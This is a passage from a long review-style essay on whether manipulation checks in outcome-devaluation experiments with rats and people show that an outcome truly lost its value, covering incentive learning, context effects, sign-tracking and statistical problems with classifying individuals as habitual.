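In extinction, the averted rats in both drug groups pressed as much as their controls. In the reacquisition test, the averted rats that had trained on salt water pressed less than their controls, as Adams's rats had, but the averted rats that had trained on eticlopride did not, even though their presses now earned a drink that had made them ill. From these two results alone, the researchers could not have ruled out that the aversion had never formed in the eticlopride rats.

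The consumption test made that explanation unlikely. In 15 minutes of free access, the averted eticlopride rats drank 4.15 ml and their controls drank 7.00 ml. Among the rats that had trained on salt water, the averted rats drank 3.26 ml and the controls 6.18 ml, so the aversion reduced drinking by about 2.9 ml in both drug groups. The averted eticlopride rats had also visited the drink dispenser less often than their controls in both earlier tests. Nelson and Killcross concluded that these rats' lever pressing had become compulsive.

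The aversion was only partial, since the averted eticlopride rats still drank more than half as much as their controls. It may have been stronger before the reacquisition test, which let the rats have the drink again without becoming ill. But an aversion of similar size was enough to reduce pressing in the rats trained on salt water, so a weak aversion does not explain the difference. Eticlopride alone does not seem to cause the effect either, since rats given a lower dose of it without amphetamine did press less for the devalued drink in reacquisition.

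A reacquisition test measures the same action that the experiment is meant to explain. If the action has become insensitive to its consequences, the animal can fail the check even though the food has lost its value. A consumption test avoids this problem because it measures a different behaviour, so it is more useful when the animal keeps pressing in both extinction and reacquisition.

### When the two devaluations disagree

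Even with a successful check, the conclusion can depend on how the experimenter devalued the reward. Vandaele, Pribut and Janak (2017), in *Lever Insertion as a Salient Stimulus Promoting Insensitivity to Outcome Devaluation*, trained rats in separate trials. In each trial, a lever came out of the wall, the rat pressed it five times, and the lever withdrew as the reward arrived. Eleven rats worked for grain pellets and twelve for a sugar solution. After five sessions, each rat had two satiety tests, one after an hour with its own reward and one after an hour with the other group's. The pellet rats pressed less after eating pellets than after drinking sugar, which suggests goal-directed action, whereas the sugar rats pressed about equally in both tests, which suggests habit.

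The researchers later devalued each group's reward with lithium. To check the aversion, they put 25 pellets or 3 ml of sugar solution in the food tray of the lever chamber. Rats that had fallen ill after their reward took much less of it than control rats, whose illness had not followed the reward. Yet in the extinction test, both the pellet rats and the sugar rats with an aversion pressed as much as the controls. The aversion to pellets was weaker than the aversion to sugar, but the result was the same in another set of pellet rats with a stronger aversion and only five sessions of training in separate trials. The pellet rats therefore counted as habitual by the illness test, although they had counted as goal-directed by the satiety test.

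The researchers suspect that the satiety test was misleading. The rats took in more calories from an hour of pellets than from an hour of sugar solution, so the pellet rats may have pressed less after pellets because they were less hungry, and might have done so for any reward. The sugar rats would have been hungrier after sugar than after pellets, which could have hidden a real drop in pressing. To test this, the researchers trained eleven more rats with sugar and gave them a control meal of carbohydrate solution that tasted different from the sugar solution but had the same calories. These rats showed no drop either, so the calorie imbalance does not explain the sugar rats' null result.

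The experimenters did not run a consumption test after the satiety sessions. As indirect evidence that the feeding worked, they cite the rats that had trained for sugar with the lever always available, which did press less after being fed sugar for an hour.

The opposite error is also possible for the pellet rats. They refused pellets in the lever chamber when the pellets were in front of them, but they may not have recalled the aversion when the tray was empty. After a meal of pellets they would not have needed to recall it, because they were still full. The researchers also took it as evidence of habit that the rats did not press less when given free rewards between trials, which made pressing less necessary. But the free rewards had no detectable effect in either group, and the researchers concede that this test may have been too weak to reveal goal-directed action. They suggest repeating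 the satiety test with two kinds of pellet that are equally filling. If pellet rats still pressed less after eating the kind they worked for than after eating the other kind, a difference in hunger could not be the reason.

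## Can a check succeed and the null result still mislead?

A rat may refuse a food when offered it, yet not take the food's lower value into account while pressing a lever for it. The manipulation check then succeeds, but the rat keeps pressing as it would out of habit. Researchers have found two ways this can happen in animals that are still capable of goal-directed action. Some rats have to taste the food again after an illness before their pressing changes. Others learn the food's new value in one place but fail to act on it in another.

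### Tasting the food again

In 1991, Balleine and Dickinson compared two explanations of how illness devalues a food, as Balleine and colleagues later summarised. In the first, the food becomes a signal of illness. A rat that fell ill after drinking sugar solution expects illness to follow sugar, so it stops working for sugar. In the second, the illness leaves a latent association that does not affect the rat's pressing until the rat drinks the sugar again. The association then makes the sugar taste disgusting, and the rat learns from tasting it that sugar is now bad. Balleine and Dickinson call this incentive learning, in which an animal learns what an outcome is worth by consuming it.

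A single illness should be enough to reduce pressing if the food becomes a signal, but if incentive learning is necessary, the rat must also taste the sugar again. Balleine and Dickinson trained thirsty rats to press a lever for sugar solution in a single session, then injected them with lithium either immediately or after a delay. Among the rats injected immediately, only those that tasted the sugar again before the extinction test pressed less. The researchers found the same in several later experiments.

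*Conditioned taste aversion versus avoidance* reports that rats without this second taste keep pressing vigorously. It also reports that giving rats an anti-nausea drug while they learn the aversion weakens the later effect on pressing. This fits the idea that nausea has to spoil the taste of the food.

Incentive learning creates a problem for the consumption test, because an animal may need to taste an outcome again to learn that its value has changed. Suppose a rat has fallen ill once after drinking sugar, keeps pressing a lever for sugar in extinction, and then drinks almost nothing when the experimenter offers it sugar. The rat may have learned that sugar was bad only from its first mouthful during the check. If so, it was still pressing for a drink it valued in the extinction test, as a goal-directed rat should. The experimenter, however, would normally conclude that the rat had known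 all along that sugar was bad and had pressed regardless. Postponing the check until after the test does not solve this problem, because the check can itself cause the change in value that it seems to confirm.

Rats also need this kind of experience after changes in hunger and thirst, as *The positive valence system, adaptive behaviour and the origins of reward* explains. In one experiment, hungry rats learned to press a lever and pull a chain, one for food pellets and the other for sugar solution. When the experimenters later made them thirsty instead of hungry, the rats worked harder for the sugar solution only if they had already drunk it while thirsty. Similarly, rats that have learned to press for food while hungry do not press less after they stop being hungry until they have eaten that food in their new state.

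Many devaluation procedures include this experience without a special step. A rat given several pairings of food and illness tastes the food again at the second pairing, and a rat that eats its fill of a food tastes it while becoming full. Incentive learning is therefore mainly a concern when the experimenter pairs the food with illness only once or reduces the animal's hunger with another food.

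### Actions near to and far from the food

Rescorla found in 1992 and 1994 that rats do not always need the second taste. His hungry rats learned to press a lever and pull a chain, one for food pellets and the other for sugar solution. He then paired one food with illness a single time and let the rats choose between the lever and the chain in extinction. They made less use of the action that had earned that food, although they had not tasted it since falling ill.

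Balleine and colleagues attribute the disagreement to a difference in equipment. In Balleine and Dickinson's chambers, a rat had to push open a panel to reach the food tray, so another action came between pressing the lever and getting the sugar. Devaluation reduced panel pushing whether or not the rats had tasted the sugar again. Rescorla's chambers had no panel, so pressing or pulling came closer to the food in the sequence of actions. A 1995 experiment supports this explanation, since removing the panel made lever pressing directly sensitive to a change in the rats' motivational state.

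Balleine and colleagues tested the idea with illness in their chain experiments, with the panels fixed open. In the first experiment, described earlier, illness reduced only the later of the two actions in extinction, but both fell once the sequence earned sugar again. The rats had learned how the sequence worked. They were most likely to perform the later action within two seconds of the earlier one, and performing the later action did not make the earlier one more likely.

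In a second experiment, the researchers gave another sixteen rats lithium immediately after their only session with sugar. The next day, they put the rats back in the chambers, with the levers and chains removed. Eight rats received thirty servings of sugar solution, about 1.5 ml in total, and the other eight received the same amount of water. In the extinction test a day later, the rats given sugar performed the earlier action less often than the rats given water, but the two groups performed the later action about equally often.

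Two days after the extinction test, the sequence earned sugar again, and both groups cut back on both actions to a similar extent. The rats that had received water therefore had about as strong an aversion as the others.

If the researchers had measured only the earlier action in rats without the second taste, they could easily have called it a habit. In those rats, illness had no detectable effect on the action in extinction, and the reacquisition test confirmed the aversion. But drinking a little sugar, with nothing to press or pull, reduced the action in the other rats. A habit should not change after that, because nothing happened to the link between the situation and the action. The earlier action evidently depended on the value of sugar, and the rats without the second taste had lacked the experience they needed to update that value.

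These results make the explanation of Rescorla's findings plausible, but do not prove it. His rats were also hungry rather than thirsty, and they chose between actions that produced two different foods, which may have made a small change in value easier to detect.

It is less clear why the later action responds to illness without a second taste. In one of the two explanations Balleine and colleagues discuss, the rat associates the later action with the most noticeable features of the sugar and the earlier action with less noticeable ones. Illness would mainly devalue the noticeable features, and the others would lose their value only when the rat experienced them together with the now disgusting ones.

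The other possibility is that the two actions depend on different kinds of motivation. The rat may learn to associate the last lever or chain with sugar, so that seeing it excites the rat and makes it respond more. Illness would remove this excitement immediately, while the earlier action would depend on what the rat had learned about sugar by drinking it. Corbit and Balleine found some support for this in 2003. A separately trained signal for food increased the later action in a sequence but not the earlier one, while incentive learning changed only the earlier one.

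If this second explanation is right, a drop in how often the rat performs the last action before the food is weaker evidence of goal-directed action than it appears. The rat may press less because the lever has become less exciting, without considering what pressing leads to.

In the maze, collecting a key is an earlier action in this sense, because the agent still has to reach a chest and open it. Opening worthless chests gives the agent something like the second taste. A language model that has only read an announcement lacks that experience, though, unlike a rat, it may not need it.

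*The effect of lesions of the insular cortex on instrumental conditioning* (2000) describes rats with damage to a region of the cortex involved in taste. These rats learned which action earned which food as well as intact rats did. But letting them eat their fill of one food reduced their work for it less than it did in intact rats, and this deficit appeared only in extinction, when actions earned no food. Another experiment in the paper found the same pattern for incentive learning, in which rats learn a food's value by tasting it in a new motivational state. The damage seems to impair the rats' memory of how a food tastes, which matters most when the food is absent. A check that offers the food would probably miss this problem.

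### Five hours after a meal

Where the rat eats can also matter. French researchers taught 24 rats to press one lever for grain pellets and another for sugar pellets. Each rat then spent an hour in a feeding cage in a different room, where it could eat as much as it liked of one kind of pellet. Eight rats went to the levers immediately afterwards, eight after two hours and eight after five. Each rat had ten minutes with both levers, but pressing earned nothing. The rats then returned to the feeding cages, where they could eat both kinds of pellet for ten minutes.

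All three groups ate less of the kind they had filled up on. The rats tested immediately or after two hours also pressed less for it. Those tested after five hours showed no significant difference in pressing between the levers. The researchers repeated the experiment with 24 new rats, all tested at the same time of day, and found the same pattern.

Habit is an unlikely explanation for the null result after five hours. All the groups had the same training, and there is no obvious reason why a rat's pressing should become habitual as it gets hungry again. But the rats had eaten their fill in the feeding cages, where the consumption test also took place, and the levers were elsewhere. The researchers therefore trained sixteen more rats, fed half in the lever chamber and half in the feeding cages until they were full, and tested them all after five hours. The rats fed in the lever chamber pressed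 much less for the food they had eaten than for the other food (p < 0.001). Those fed in the feeding cages again showed no significant difference, and the two groups differed significantly (p = 0.01).

The researchers suggest that after five hours a rat has two memories of the food's value, one from training and one from the recent meal, and that its surroundings influence which one it recalls. Since the rats that ate in the lever chamber had also trained there, the experiment does not show whether the meal has to happen where the rats trained, where they are tested, or both.

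In this last experiment, every rat took the consumption test in the lever chamber. The rats still ate less of the food they had filled up on, and the two groups did not differ detectably. So even a check in the lever chamber did not reveal why one group had failed to adjust its pressing. Seeing and tasting the pellets may have reminded those rats of their meal, while the lever alone did not.

However, the null results after five hours are weak evidence that pressing didn't differ between the levers. In the second experiment, the p-value was 0.06, and the 95% confidence interval for the difference ran from −0.02 to 2.05 standard deviations, where positive values mean less pressing for the devalued food. The interval barely includes zero, and its midpoint, about one standard deviation, is a large difference. The intervals in the other two experiments, −0.29 to 1.87 and −0.16 to 1.39, also lie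 mostly above zero.

Stouffer's method, a standard way to combine p-values from independent experiments, gives a combined p-value of about 0.004 for the three results. The rats therefore probably pressed somewhat less for the devalued food after five hours, even when they had eaten elsewhere. The experiments are good evidence that a long delay combined with a change of place weakens the effect of devaluation on pressing, but not that it removes the effect.

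In *Contexts Paired with Junk Food Impair Goal-Directed Behavior in Rats*, rats that had eaten their fill of one food had extinction tests in three settings: the one where they had trained, one they associated with ordinary chow and one they associated with junk food. They pressed less for the devalued food in the training and chow settings but not in the junk-food setting (p = 0.58). The same rats would count as goal-directed or habitual depending only on where they were tested. The junk-food setting may have triggered habitual pressing, or it may have interfered with recalling what the food was now worth. Confirming that the rats had tired of the food would not distinguish between these explanations.

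### The sign-tracking dispute

A dispute about sign-tracking also concerns whether an aversion carries over from one place to another. In these experiments, a lever comes out of the wall for several seconds and food follows, whatever the rat does. Some rats, called sign-trackers, approach the lever and press or gnaw it. Others, called goal-trackers, go to the food tray. Touching the lever is therefore not an instrumental action, but researchers use devaluation to ask a similar question, whether the lever attracts the rat because the rat expects a food it wants or because the lever itself has become attractive.

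Morrison, Bamkole and Nicola (2015), in *Sign Tracking, but Not Goal Tracking, is Resistant to Outcome Devaluation*, trained 48 rats with sugar solution as the reward. Half of the rats then drank sugar solution in their home cages and received lithium immediately afterwards, in a single pairing. The other half received the lithium and the sugar on separate days. In extinction, the rats with the aversion touched the lever more than they had during training and tended to visit the tray less. Many of them drank no sugar when tested in their home cages one to three hours later. Morrison and colleagues concluded that sign-tracking does not depend on the rat's representation of the reward.

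The rats had an aversion to sugar in their home cages. But they had not tasted sugar between the illness and the extinction test, and the researchers did not check whether the aversion carried over to the lever chamber. The drop in tray visits suggests that some rats recalled it there, but nearly all of the drop came from the goal-trackers. The sign-trackers visited the tray about as often as before, so none of their behaviour in the lever chamber showed that they had recalled the aversion.

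In *Sign-tracking behavior is sensitive to outcome devaluation in a devaluation context-dependent manner*, Amaya, Stott and Smith tested whether it matters where the outcome is devalued. Twenty rats had twelve sessions in which one lever came before two grain pellets and another came before nothing. The researchers then paired the pellets with lithium, either in the lever chamber with the levers withdrawn (ten rats) or in plastic tubs in a separate location (the other ten). They continued until the rats ate almost no pellets, which took six or seven pairings in the lever chamber and three in the tubs.

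In the extinction test, the rats that had learned the aversion in the lever chamber touched the lever less than they had at the end of training. The rats that had learned it in the tubs hardly changed, and the difference between the groups was significant (p = 0.02). The next day, when pellets again followed the lever, the rats that had refused pellets in the tubs ate well over half of them, while the other group ate far fewer. An experimenter who had checked only in the tubs would have concluded the devaluation was complete, and might have taken the continued sign-tracking for a habit.

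In three other experiments in the same paper, 24 rats in total had their first two pairings in transport boxes and the next ones in the lever chamber. In each experiment, the rats ate more pellets at their first pairing in the lever chamber than at their last one in the boxes, even though they had fallen ill once more in between.

Amaya and colleagues also reconsider an earlier null result from their own laboratory. In that experiment, rats kept touching the lever after three to five pairings in transport boxes. But when the rats were offered 50 pellets in the lever chamber, they still ate about 35 or 45, depending on their training. The pellets evidently still had considerable value to them there.

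The comparison between the chamber and the tubs has weaknesses. The rats in the lever chamber had about twice as many pairings, so their aversion may have lasted longer. They had also been ill there repeatedly and may have come to dislike the chamber, which could have made them less active. A separate experiment tested this by giving sixteen rats lithium in the lever chamber, only half of which had eaten pellets first. Those that had eaten pellets reduced their lever contacts more, so illness in the chamber does not explain the whole drop. However, these rats had at most three injections there, compared with six or seven in the main comparison.

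A 2018 experiment by Derman and colleagues, which Amaya and colleagues discuss, rules out a general dislike of the chamber more convincingly. Two levers each preceded a different food, and the researchers paired one of the foods with illness in the lever chamber. Afterwards, the rats touched that food's lever less than the other. If they had merely disliked the chamber, they should have avoided both levers equally.

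*Effects of Limited and Extended Pavlovian Training on Devaluation Sensitivity* reports a result that is harder to explain by a change of place. After 17 training sessions, 19 rats had pellets paired twice with lithium-induced illness in their home cages, and 19 control rats received pellets and lithium on separate days. In extinction, the goal-trackers and intermediate rats with the aversion responded less than their controls, but the sign-trackers did not. About three hours later, the researchers put 50 pellets in the tray of the lever chamber. The rats with the aversion ate far fewer than the controls, and the sign-trackers did not differ significantly from the others.

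The sign-trackers' aversion had therefore carried over to the lever chamber, at least when pellets were in front of them. Incentive learning is also an unlikely explanation, because they had tasted the pellets after their first illness, during the second pairing.

| Rats | Place of aversion training | Pellets or sugar in the lever chamber | Lever contacts in extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Morrison and colleagues, rats with aversion | Home cage, 1 pairing | Not offered | Did not fall |
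| Amaya and colleagues, tub group | Plastic tubs, 3 pairings | Ate well over half | Hardly changed |
| Amaya and colleagues, chamber group | Lever chamber, 6–7 pairings | Ate far less than the tub group | Fell |
| *Effects of Limited and Extended Pavlovian Training on Devaluation Sensitivity*, sign-trackers | Home cage, 2 pairings | Ate far less than controls | Did not fall |

The last row shows that an aversion can carry over to the lever chamber without reducing sign-tracking. The paper suggests that sign-trackers have difficulty inferring the value of an absent food from an experience in another place. This explanation fits a separate satiety experiment that required less inference, in which sign-trackers with a similar amount of training touched the lever less when they were full of the pellets.

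On this explanation, sign-trackers can act on a food's value but fail to recall that value when the food is absent. If their behaviour were habitual, they would recall the value and touch the lever anyway. A check with pellets in the tray cannot distinguish these possibilities, because the pellets may help the rat recall the value.

The paper also gives a reason for caution about experiments in which rats fall ill in the lever chamber. These rats may associate the chamber itself with the bad food or with illness, so being there makes them respond less and they have less need to work out the food's value. A drop in responding then shows less about what the rats would infer from an experience elsewhere. Doing the aversion training in the lever chamber therefore makes the test more likely to detect an effect of devaluation, but less demanding as a test of foresight.

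A similar disagreement concerns instrumental lever pressing. Vandaele and colleagues concluded from their experiment with pellets and sugar that the aversion had carried over readily from the home cage to the lever chamber. Amaya and colleagues point out that these rats still ate about half of the devalued food in the chamber, and compare them to the tub group in their own experiment. But as described earlier, the rats with a stronger aversion kept pressing too, so an incomplete aversion probably does not fully explain the pressing.

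### Matching the check to the test

A manipulation check should measure the outcome's value where, when and in the form that the subject needs it during the test. Place is the easiest to match. Amaya and colleagues recommend offering the food in the chamber where the extinction test took place, since if a rat rejects it there, the aversion has evidently transferred to that chamber. Timing matters most with satiety, which wears off within hours. After a single pairing with illness, it also matters whether the rat tasted the food before the extinction test or only during the check.

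Matching the form is harder, because the usual checks present the food and the extinction test withholds it. One solution is to measure a second behaviour during the extinction test. In another of their amphetamine experiments, Nelson and Killcross recorded how often rats visited the place where the reward used to arrive. Rats with an aversion made 39% as many visits as in a baseline period, compared with 109% for the controls. Rats that had received amphetamine but no other drug showed this drop too, yet they pressed the lever as much as their controls. So during the test they had recalled something about the reward's new value, without any reward to remind them.

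Even this check can mislead. Tray visits, the last action before eating, can fall after the food is paired with illness even if the rat hasn't tasted the food again, whereas lever pressing sometimes falls only after a second taste. To address this, the experimenter can let every rat taste the food again before the extinction test, in the lever chamber with the levers withdrawn, as Balleine and colleagues did. If the rats then still press as much as controls, a lack of incentive learning is no longer a good explanation. However, eating the food without becoming ill may weaken the aversion.

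Another solution is to include subjects that should still be goal-directed, like the briefly trained rats in Adams's 1982 experiment. Garrett et al. (2023) note that rats may keep pressing the lever after a successful consumption test because of overtraining or because of the context in which they learned the aversion. A briefly trained group helps separate these two causes.

The experimenter can compare a copy of an artificial agent saved early in training, which serves as the briefly trained subject, with a copy saved late. Both get the same experience with worthless chests and then the same test in the maze. If the early copy collects fewer keys than its own control and the late copy does not, a change of surroundings alone is unlikely to explain the late copy's null result. The early copy must already have learned that keys open chests, because otherwise it would have no reason to change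 its behaviour.

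## Is it enough that the check succeeds on average?

Most of the checks on rats compare group averages. If the rats with an aversion eat much less than the controls, the experimenter concludes that the devaluation worked. That is reasonable when the final conclusion is also about the group. But researchers who study habits in people have also sorted individual participants into habitual and goal-directed ones. To do that, they need to know whether the outcome lost its value for each person, which an average does not show.

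### A training effect that did not repeat

In the experiment by Tricomi and colleagues (2009), people stopped adjusting to devaluation after three days of training. The 31 participants lay in a brain scanner and pressed keys for M&Ms or Fritos. An abstract picture on the screen signalled which snack they could earn, and a reward became available every ten seconds on average.

*Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits* (de Wit, Kindt and colleagues, 2018) reports two attempts to repeat this outside a scanner, one with 64 people in New York and one with 51 in Amsterdam. In New York, the three-day group pressed about 8,600 times in training and the one-day group about 1,900 times, yet both groups cut their pressing for the devalued snack by similar amounts. The Amsterdam result was the same. Three other experiments in the paper, in which people avoided electric shocks, avoided loud noises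 or earned points, also gave no clear evidence that longer training produces habits.

As a manipulation check, the New York participants rated how much they wanted each snack. On average they wanted the one they had just eaten much less than the other, and this difference was similar after one and three days. But the amount they ate before stopping ranged from 2.1 to 143.8 grams. Someone who stopped after 2.1 grams, which is two or three M&Ms, may already have been full from eating the day's winnings, or may have wanted to finish the experiment quickly.

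In *Determining the effects of training duration on the behavioral expression of habitual control*, Pool, Gera and colleagues (2022) then ran the experiment in four laboratories with 306 people in five samples. The check succeeded in every sample. Hunger fell, and people's liking for the devalued snack fell more than their liking for the other snack. The amount of training made no significant difference in any sample. When they pooled these samples with the earlier studies, the effect of devaluation on pressing was 0.54 standard deviations after one day of training and 0.41 after three. This difference is in the direction that Tricomi and colleagues found, but it is small and could easily be due to chance (p = 0.23).

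The noise and stress of the scanner could still have mattered. In *Characterizing habit learning in the human brain at the individual and group levels*, Gera, Bar Or and colleagues (2023) put 123 people through the task in a scanner and also found no effect of training.

### Two kinds of participant

When Pool and colleagues combined their five samples, they noticed large differences between people that were hidden by the average, which alone would have supported the conclusion that people remain goal-directed in this task after three days. They fitted a statistical model that groups people with similar scores into clusters, and two clusters described the data best. In one, 94 people had clearly cut their pressing for the devalued snack, while the other 212 people had changed little or not at all. This second cluster included 68% of the people with one day of training and 71% of those with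 three.

Gera's team found a similar majority, so both teams concluded that the task creates habits within a day. If so, further training could have little additional effect. Pool and colleagues considered whether the devaluation had failed, but set that explanation aside because the ratings had fallen so much in both training groups.

The ratings fell on average, but the claim is about 212 particular people. If ten people's liking for a snack drops by an average of four points, each person's liking may have dropped by four, or five people's may have dropped by eight and the others' not at all. With 300 people, a devaluation that worked in only a third of them would still produce a highly significant average drop, and about a third of the people in this study, 94 of 306, were in the cluster that adjusted.

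### Money in place of food

Vázquez-Millán and colleagues designed their gold bar and diamond experiment to leave less doubt about whether people still wanted the devalued outcome. After being told that one of the two would now cost money, each participant rated both from −5 (very unpleasant) to 5 (very pleasant), then took the extinction test.

The researchers measured each person's change in pressing with a behavioural adaptation index:

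(valued after − valued before) − (devalued after − devalued before)

Each term is a rate of pressing, so the index is positive if pressing for the devalued outcome fell more than pressing for the valued one. The success of the devaluation was measured with a separate devaluation efficacy index, which is the rating of the valued outcome minus the rating of the devalued one. Each invented participant in this table presses equally often for both outcomes before the announcement and keeps pressing for the valued one at the same rate afterwards.

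| | Presses per second for the devalued outcome, before → after | Adaptation index | Ratings, valued and devalued | Efficacy index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 3 → 1 | 2 | 4 and −4 | 8 |
| Ben | 3 → 2.8 | 0.2 | 4 and 2 | 2 |
| Carla | 0.3 → 0 | 0.3 | 4 and −4 | 8 |

Ana understood the announcement and acted on it. Ben hardly changed how much he pressed, but he still likes the devalued outcome, so we don't need to assume a habit to explain his pressing.

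Carla shows a flaw in the adaptation index. She has stopped pressing for the devalued outcome, yet her score is close to Ben's because she never pressed much to begin with. Vázquez-Millán and colleagues found real participants like her, who never pressed for the devalued outcome during the test but were still assigned to the "insensitive" cluster. Dividing the change by each person's original rate would avoid this, but the result would be unreliable for people who press very little.

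Before collecting the data, the researchers predicted a single goal-directed cluster, but two clusters again fitted best. This time 71 people were in the cluster that clearly adjusted and 36 were in the other. Even those 36 mostly scored above zero, and their average was about the same as that of the *sensitive* clusters in the earlier studies. The cluster names are therefore only relative, because the model sorts people into higher and lower scorers, and the lower scorers need not be habitual.

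The two indices were correlated (Spearman's rho = 0.32), so the people for whom the devaluation had worked better tended to adjust more. Spearman's rho compares the order of the participants on the two measures, and is 1 if the orders match and around 0 if they are unrelated.

They then reanalysed the two earlier datasets. Those participants had rated the snacks both before and after eating, so the researchers could use the change in liking. If someone's rating falls from 4 to 3 for the valued snack and from 4 to −1 for the devalued one, their pleasantness change index is (3 − 4) − (−1 − 4) = 4. The correlation between this index and the adaptation index was 0.20 in Pool's data and 0.28 in Gera's. The change in hunger was not significantly correlated with the adaptation index in either dataset.

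### What the correlations support

Vázquez-Millán and colleagues conclude that most of the people who seemed habitual were goal-directed people for whom devaluation had failed. The correlations support this conclusion but are too weak to establish it on their own. A rho of 0.20 means that people's ranks on one measure account for only 4% of the variation in their ranks on the other, and a rho of 0.32 means they account for only about 10%. None of these analyses was planned in advance.

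The true relation may well be stronger, because a single rating is noisy and noise weakens a correlation. The usual correction divides the observed correlation by the square root of the product of the two measures' reliabilities. Nobody knows the reliabilities here, but if both were 0.5, a correlation of 0.20 would correspond to 0.40 between the underlying quantities.

A more serious problem is that such a correlation would appear even if Pool's interpretation were right. Suppose the 212 people were habitual and the other 94 goal-directed. Among the 94, those who had gone off the snack most would adjust most, and that alone could produce a modest positive correlation across all 306. So the correlation is evidence that some people adjust in proportion to how well the devaluation worked, which both sides can accept. It is much weaker evidence about the people who did not adjust.

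The published statistics also limit how much a failed devaluation can explain. If the average shift is large compared with the differences between people, it cannot come from a small minority. In a before-and-after comparison like this one, the share of people who shifted in the expected direction must be at least about as large as partial eta squared, an effect size that Pool and colleagues report for each sample. For the relative liking of the two snacks, it ranged from 0.43 in Tel Aviv to 0.74 in one of the Pasadena samples. Across all five samples, this means that liking shifted in the expected direction for at least 170 or so of the 306 people, but only 94 were in the cluster that adjusted their pressing. At least 75 or so people must therefore have come to like the devalued snack less, relative to the other, and still hardly changed their pressing, though their liking may have shifted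 only slightly.

The ratings and the pressing may also have a common cause. A participant who is hurrying may leave the rating unchanged and keep pressing as before. A participant who guesses what the researchers are looking for may lower both. In New York, people gave their final ratings only after the extinction test, so they may have based them partly on how they had just pressed.

The people who did not adjust also differ between the datasets. In Gera's data, they rated the devalued snack as more pleasant than the other participants did. In Pool's data, the clearest difference was that they rated the snack that had not been devalued as less pleasant, although this difference was not significant after correction for multiple comparisons. The meal may have made both snacks less appealing to them, which would give a goal-directed person little reason to prefer one key to the other.

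Even a perfectly accurate rating might measure the wrong value. Gera's participants rated how pleasant a piece of the snack would be at that moment, which doesn't show whether they wanted some for later. Vázquez-Millán and colleagues cite research in which devaluation had less effect when participants could take the food home.

The experiment itself is therefore the strongest support for their view. When the reward was money, about a third of participants were in the less sensitive cluster, compared with more than two thirds in Pool's samples. The reward and the method of devaluation both changed, so the comparison does not show which was responsible. Even so, the result is hard to reconcile with the claim that this kind of task makes most people act out of habit within a day.

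Pool and colleagues had also found a possible reason for the differences between people. Among the 199 who completed the questionnaires, longer training seemed to produce habits only in those with low anxiety and worry, while the others seemed to act out of habit from the start. This analysis was exploratory too, and Vázquez-Millán and colleagues did not find the pattern in their participants.

The training effect could also be missing even if the devaluation worked perfectly, because people in these tests press at their own pace and may have time to notice a habit and override it. In *Naturally disengaging control to reveal habits*, people had to switch between two sets of learned responses. Those with more practice favoured the practised set more when they responded after about half a second to a second, but this effect had largely gone after two and a half to three seconds. If the same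 applies to key pressing, someone who stops pressing for a devalued snack may still have formed a habit. *A novel free-operant framework enables experimental habit induction in humans* (2023) attributes the difficulty of inducing habits partly to laboratory training, which is short and concentrated, whereas everyday habits form over weeks or months.

### Coins that people leave on the table

A more direct way to find out whether non-adjusters still want the outcome is to see whether people who demonstrably do not want it keep working for it. Gillan, Otto and colleagues (2015), in *Model-based learning protects against forming habits*, came close to this with 90 people recruited online. The participants chose between pictures to earn gold and silver coins worth 25 cents each, and every choice cost one cent. After 200 choices, a message told them that their container for one kind of coin was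 full, so more of those coins would earn them nothing.

Participants then had four seconds to grab coins from a display of ten gold and ten silver ones. On average they took 5.41 of the valued coins and 0.6 of the devalued ones. Given the spread the paper reports, more than half of the participants must have taken no devalued coins. In the test that followed, they had ten chances to pay for a choice that could lead to each kind of coin, without seeing the results. Many people responded only for the valued coin, but many others responded equally often for both.

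How strongly someone preferred the valued coins in the grab did not significantly predict how well they adjusted in the test (rho = 0.12, p = 0.28). Gillan and colleagues inferred that the continued responding was habitual because it was unrelated to how much the person currently valued the coins.

The average of 0.6 coins is good evidence that the devaluation worked for most people. The missing correlation is weaker evidence than it seems, because with 90 people, a 95% confidence interval around 0.12 runs from about −0.09 to 0.32. That range just about includes all three correlations that Vázquez-Millán and colleagues reported, so the two papers' numbers are compatible even though they appear to disagree.

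Scores on the check also varied little, which makes a correlation harder to detect. Suppose that in a varied group of people, a check correlates at 0.5 with the change in behaviour. In a group whose scores on the check are half as spread out, the correlation would be about 0.28, and with a quarter of the spread it would be about 0.14, even though an extra point on the check would go with the same change in behaviour in all three groups.

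The limited variation in scores partly reflected how quickly people collected coins. The score was the number of valued coins taken minus the number of devalued ones. Someone who took seven valued coins would score 7, and someone slower with the mouse who took four would score 4, even if neither took any devalued coins. A score based on the share of collected coins that were valued would be the same for both.

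Whether a lack of variation is a problem depends on its cause. If nearly everyone has stopped wanting the coin, a failed devaluation cannot explain why many of them keep working for it, and the missing correlation is not a problem. If the check is too easy, people who differ in how much they want the coin will all get the top score. This check was certainly easy, because the coins were in plain view seconds after the announcement.

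In a second experiment with 95 people and a redesigned task, preference in the grab *was* related to adjustment in the test, though only just (p = 0.05). The number of times someone had failed a quiz on the instructions was also related to adjustment. This weakens the claim that continued responding is unrelated to how well the devaluation worked.

In *Distributed activity in the human posterior putamen distinguishes goal-directed from habitual control*, Johri, Kluen and colleagues (2026) applied the check to each person. Participants swiped left or right for gold and silver coins, learned that the container for one kind was full, and then picked ten coins from a display. The researchers excluded anyone who picked fewer than eight of the valued kind. In the test, the remaining participants could swipe either way for 90 seconds without feedback. Of the first 108 healthy participants analysed,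 53 divided their swipes evenly enough to be classified as habitual.

This is a much better answer to the objection that such people still want the coin, because all 53 had shown individually that they preferred the other one. But they were not necessarily swiping out of habit. The researchers also asked which swipe earned which coin, and people who knew were more likely to be goal-directed (p = 0.003). Someone who has forgotten will swipe both ways about equally, however little they want one of the coins. Each subject therefore needs two checks, one on how much they value the outcome and one on whether they know what produces it.

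### The cost of dropping those who fail

Excluding people who fail the check is a good remedy for some purposes. Johri and colleagues wanted to know whether brain activity during training differed between people who later adjusted and people who did not, and participants who had missed the announcement would have obscured that difference. Exclusion is riskier when testing whether one group is more habitual than another. Random assignment makes the groups comparable at the start, but the check comes after training. If training affects who passes, the groups are no longer comparable after the exclusions.

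In a hypothetical experiment, one group of 100 people trains for a day and another for three days. In each group, 50 people are attentive and 50 are not. All the attentive people pass the check, and 90% of them adjust their pressing. Of the inattentive people, 30% adjust, whether or not they pass. Longer training has no effect on how people press, but it makes the announcement easier to follow, so 10 of the inattentive people pass after one day and 40 after three.

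| People who adjusted | One day | Three days |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 60 of 100 (60%) | 60 of 100 (60%) |
| Only those who passed the check | 48 of 60 (80%) | 57 of 90 (63%) |

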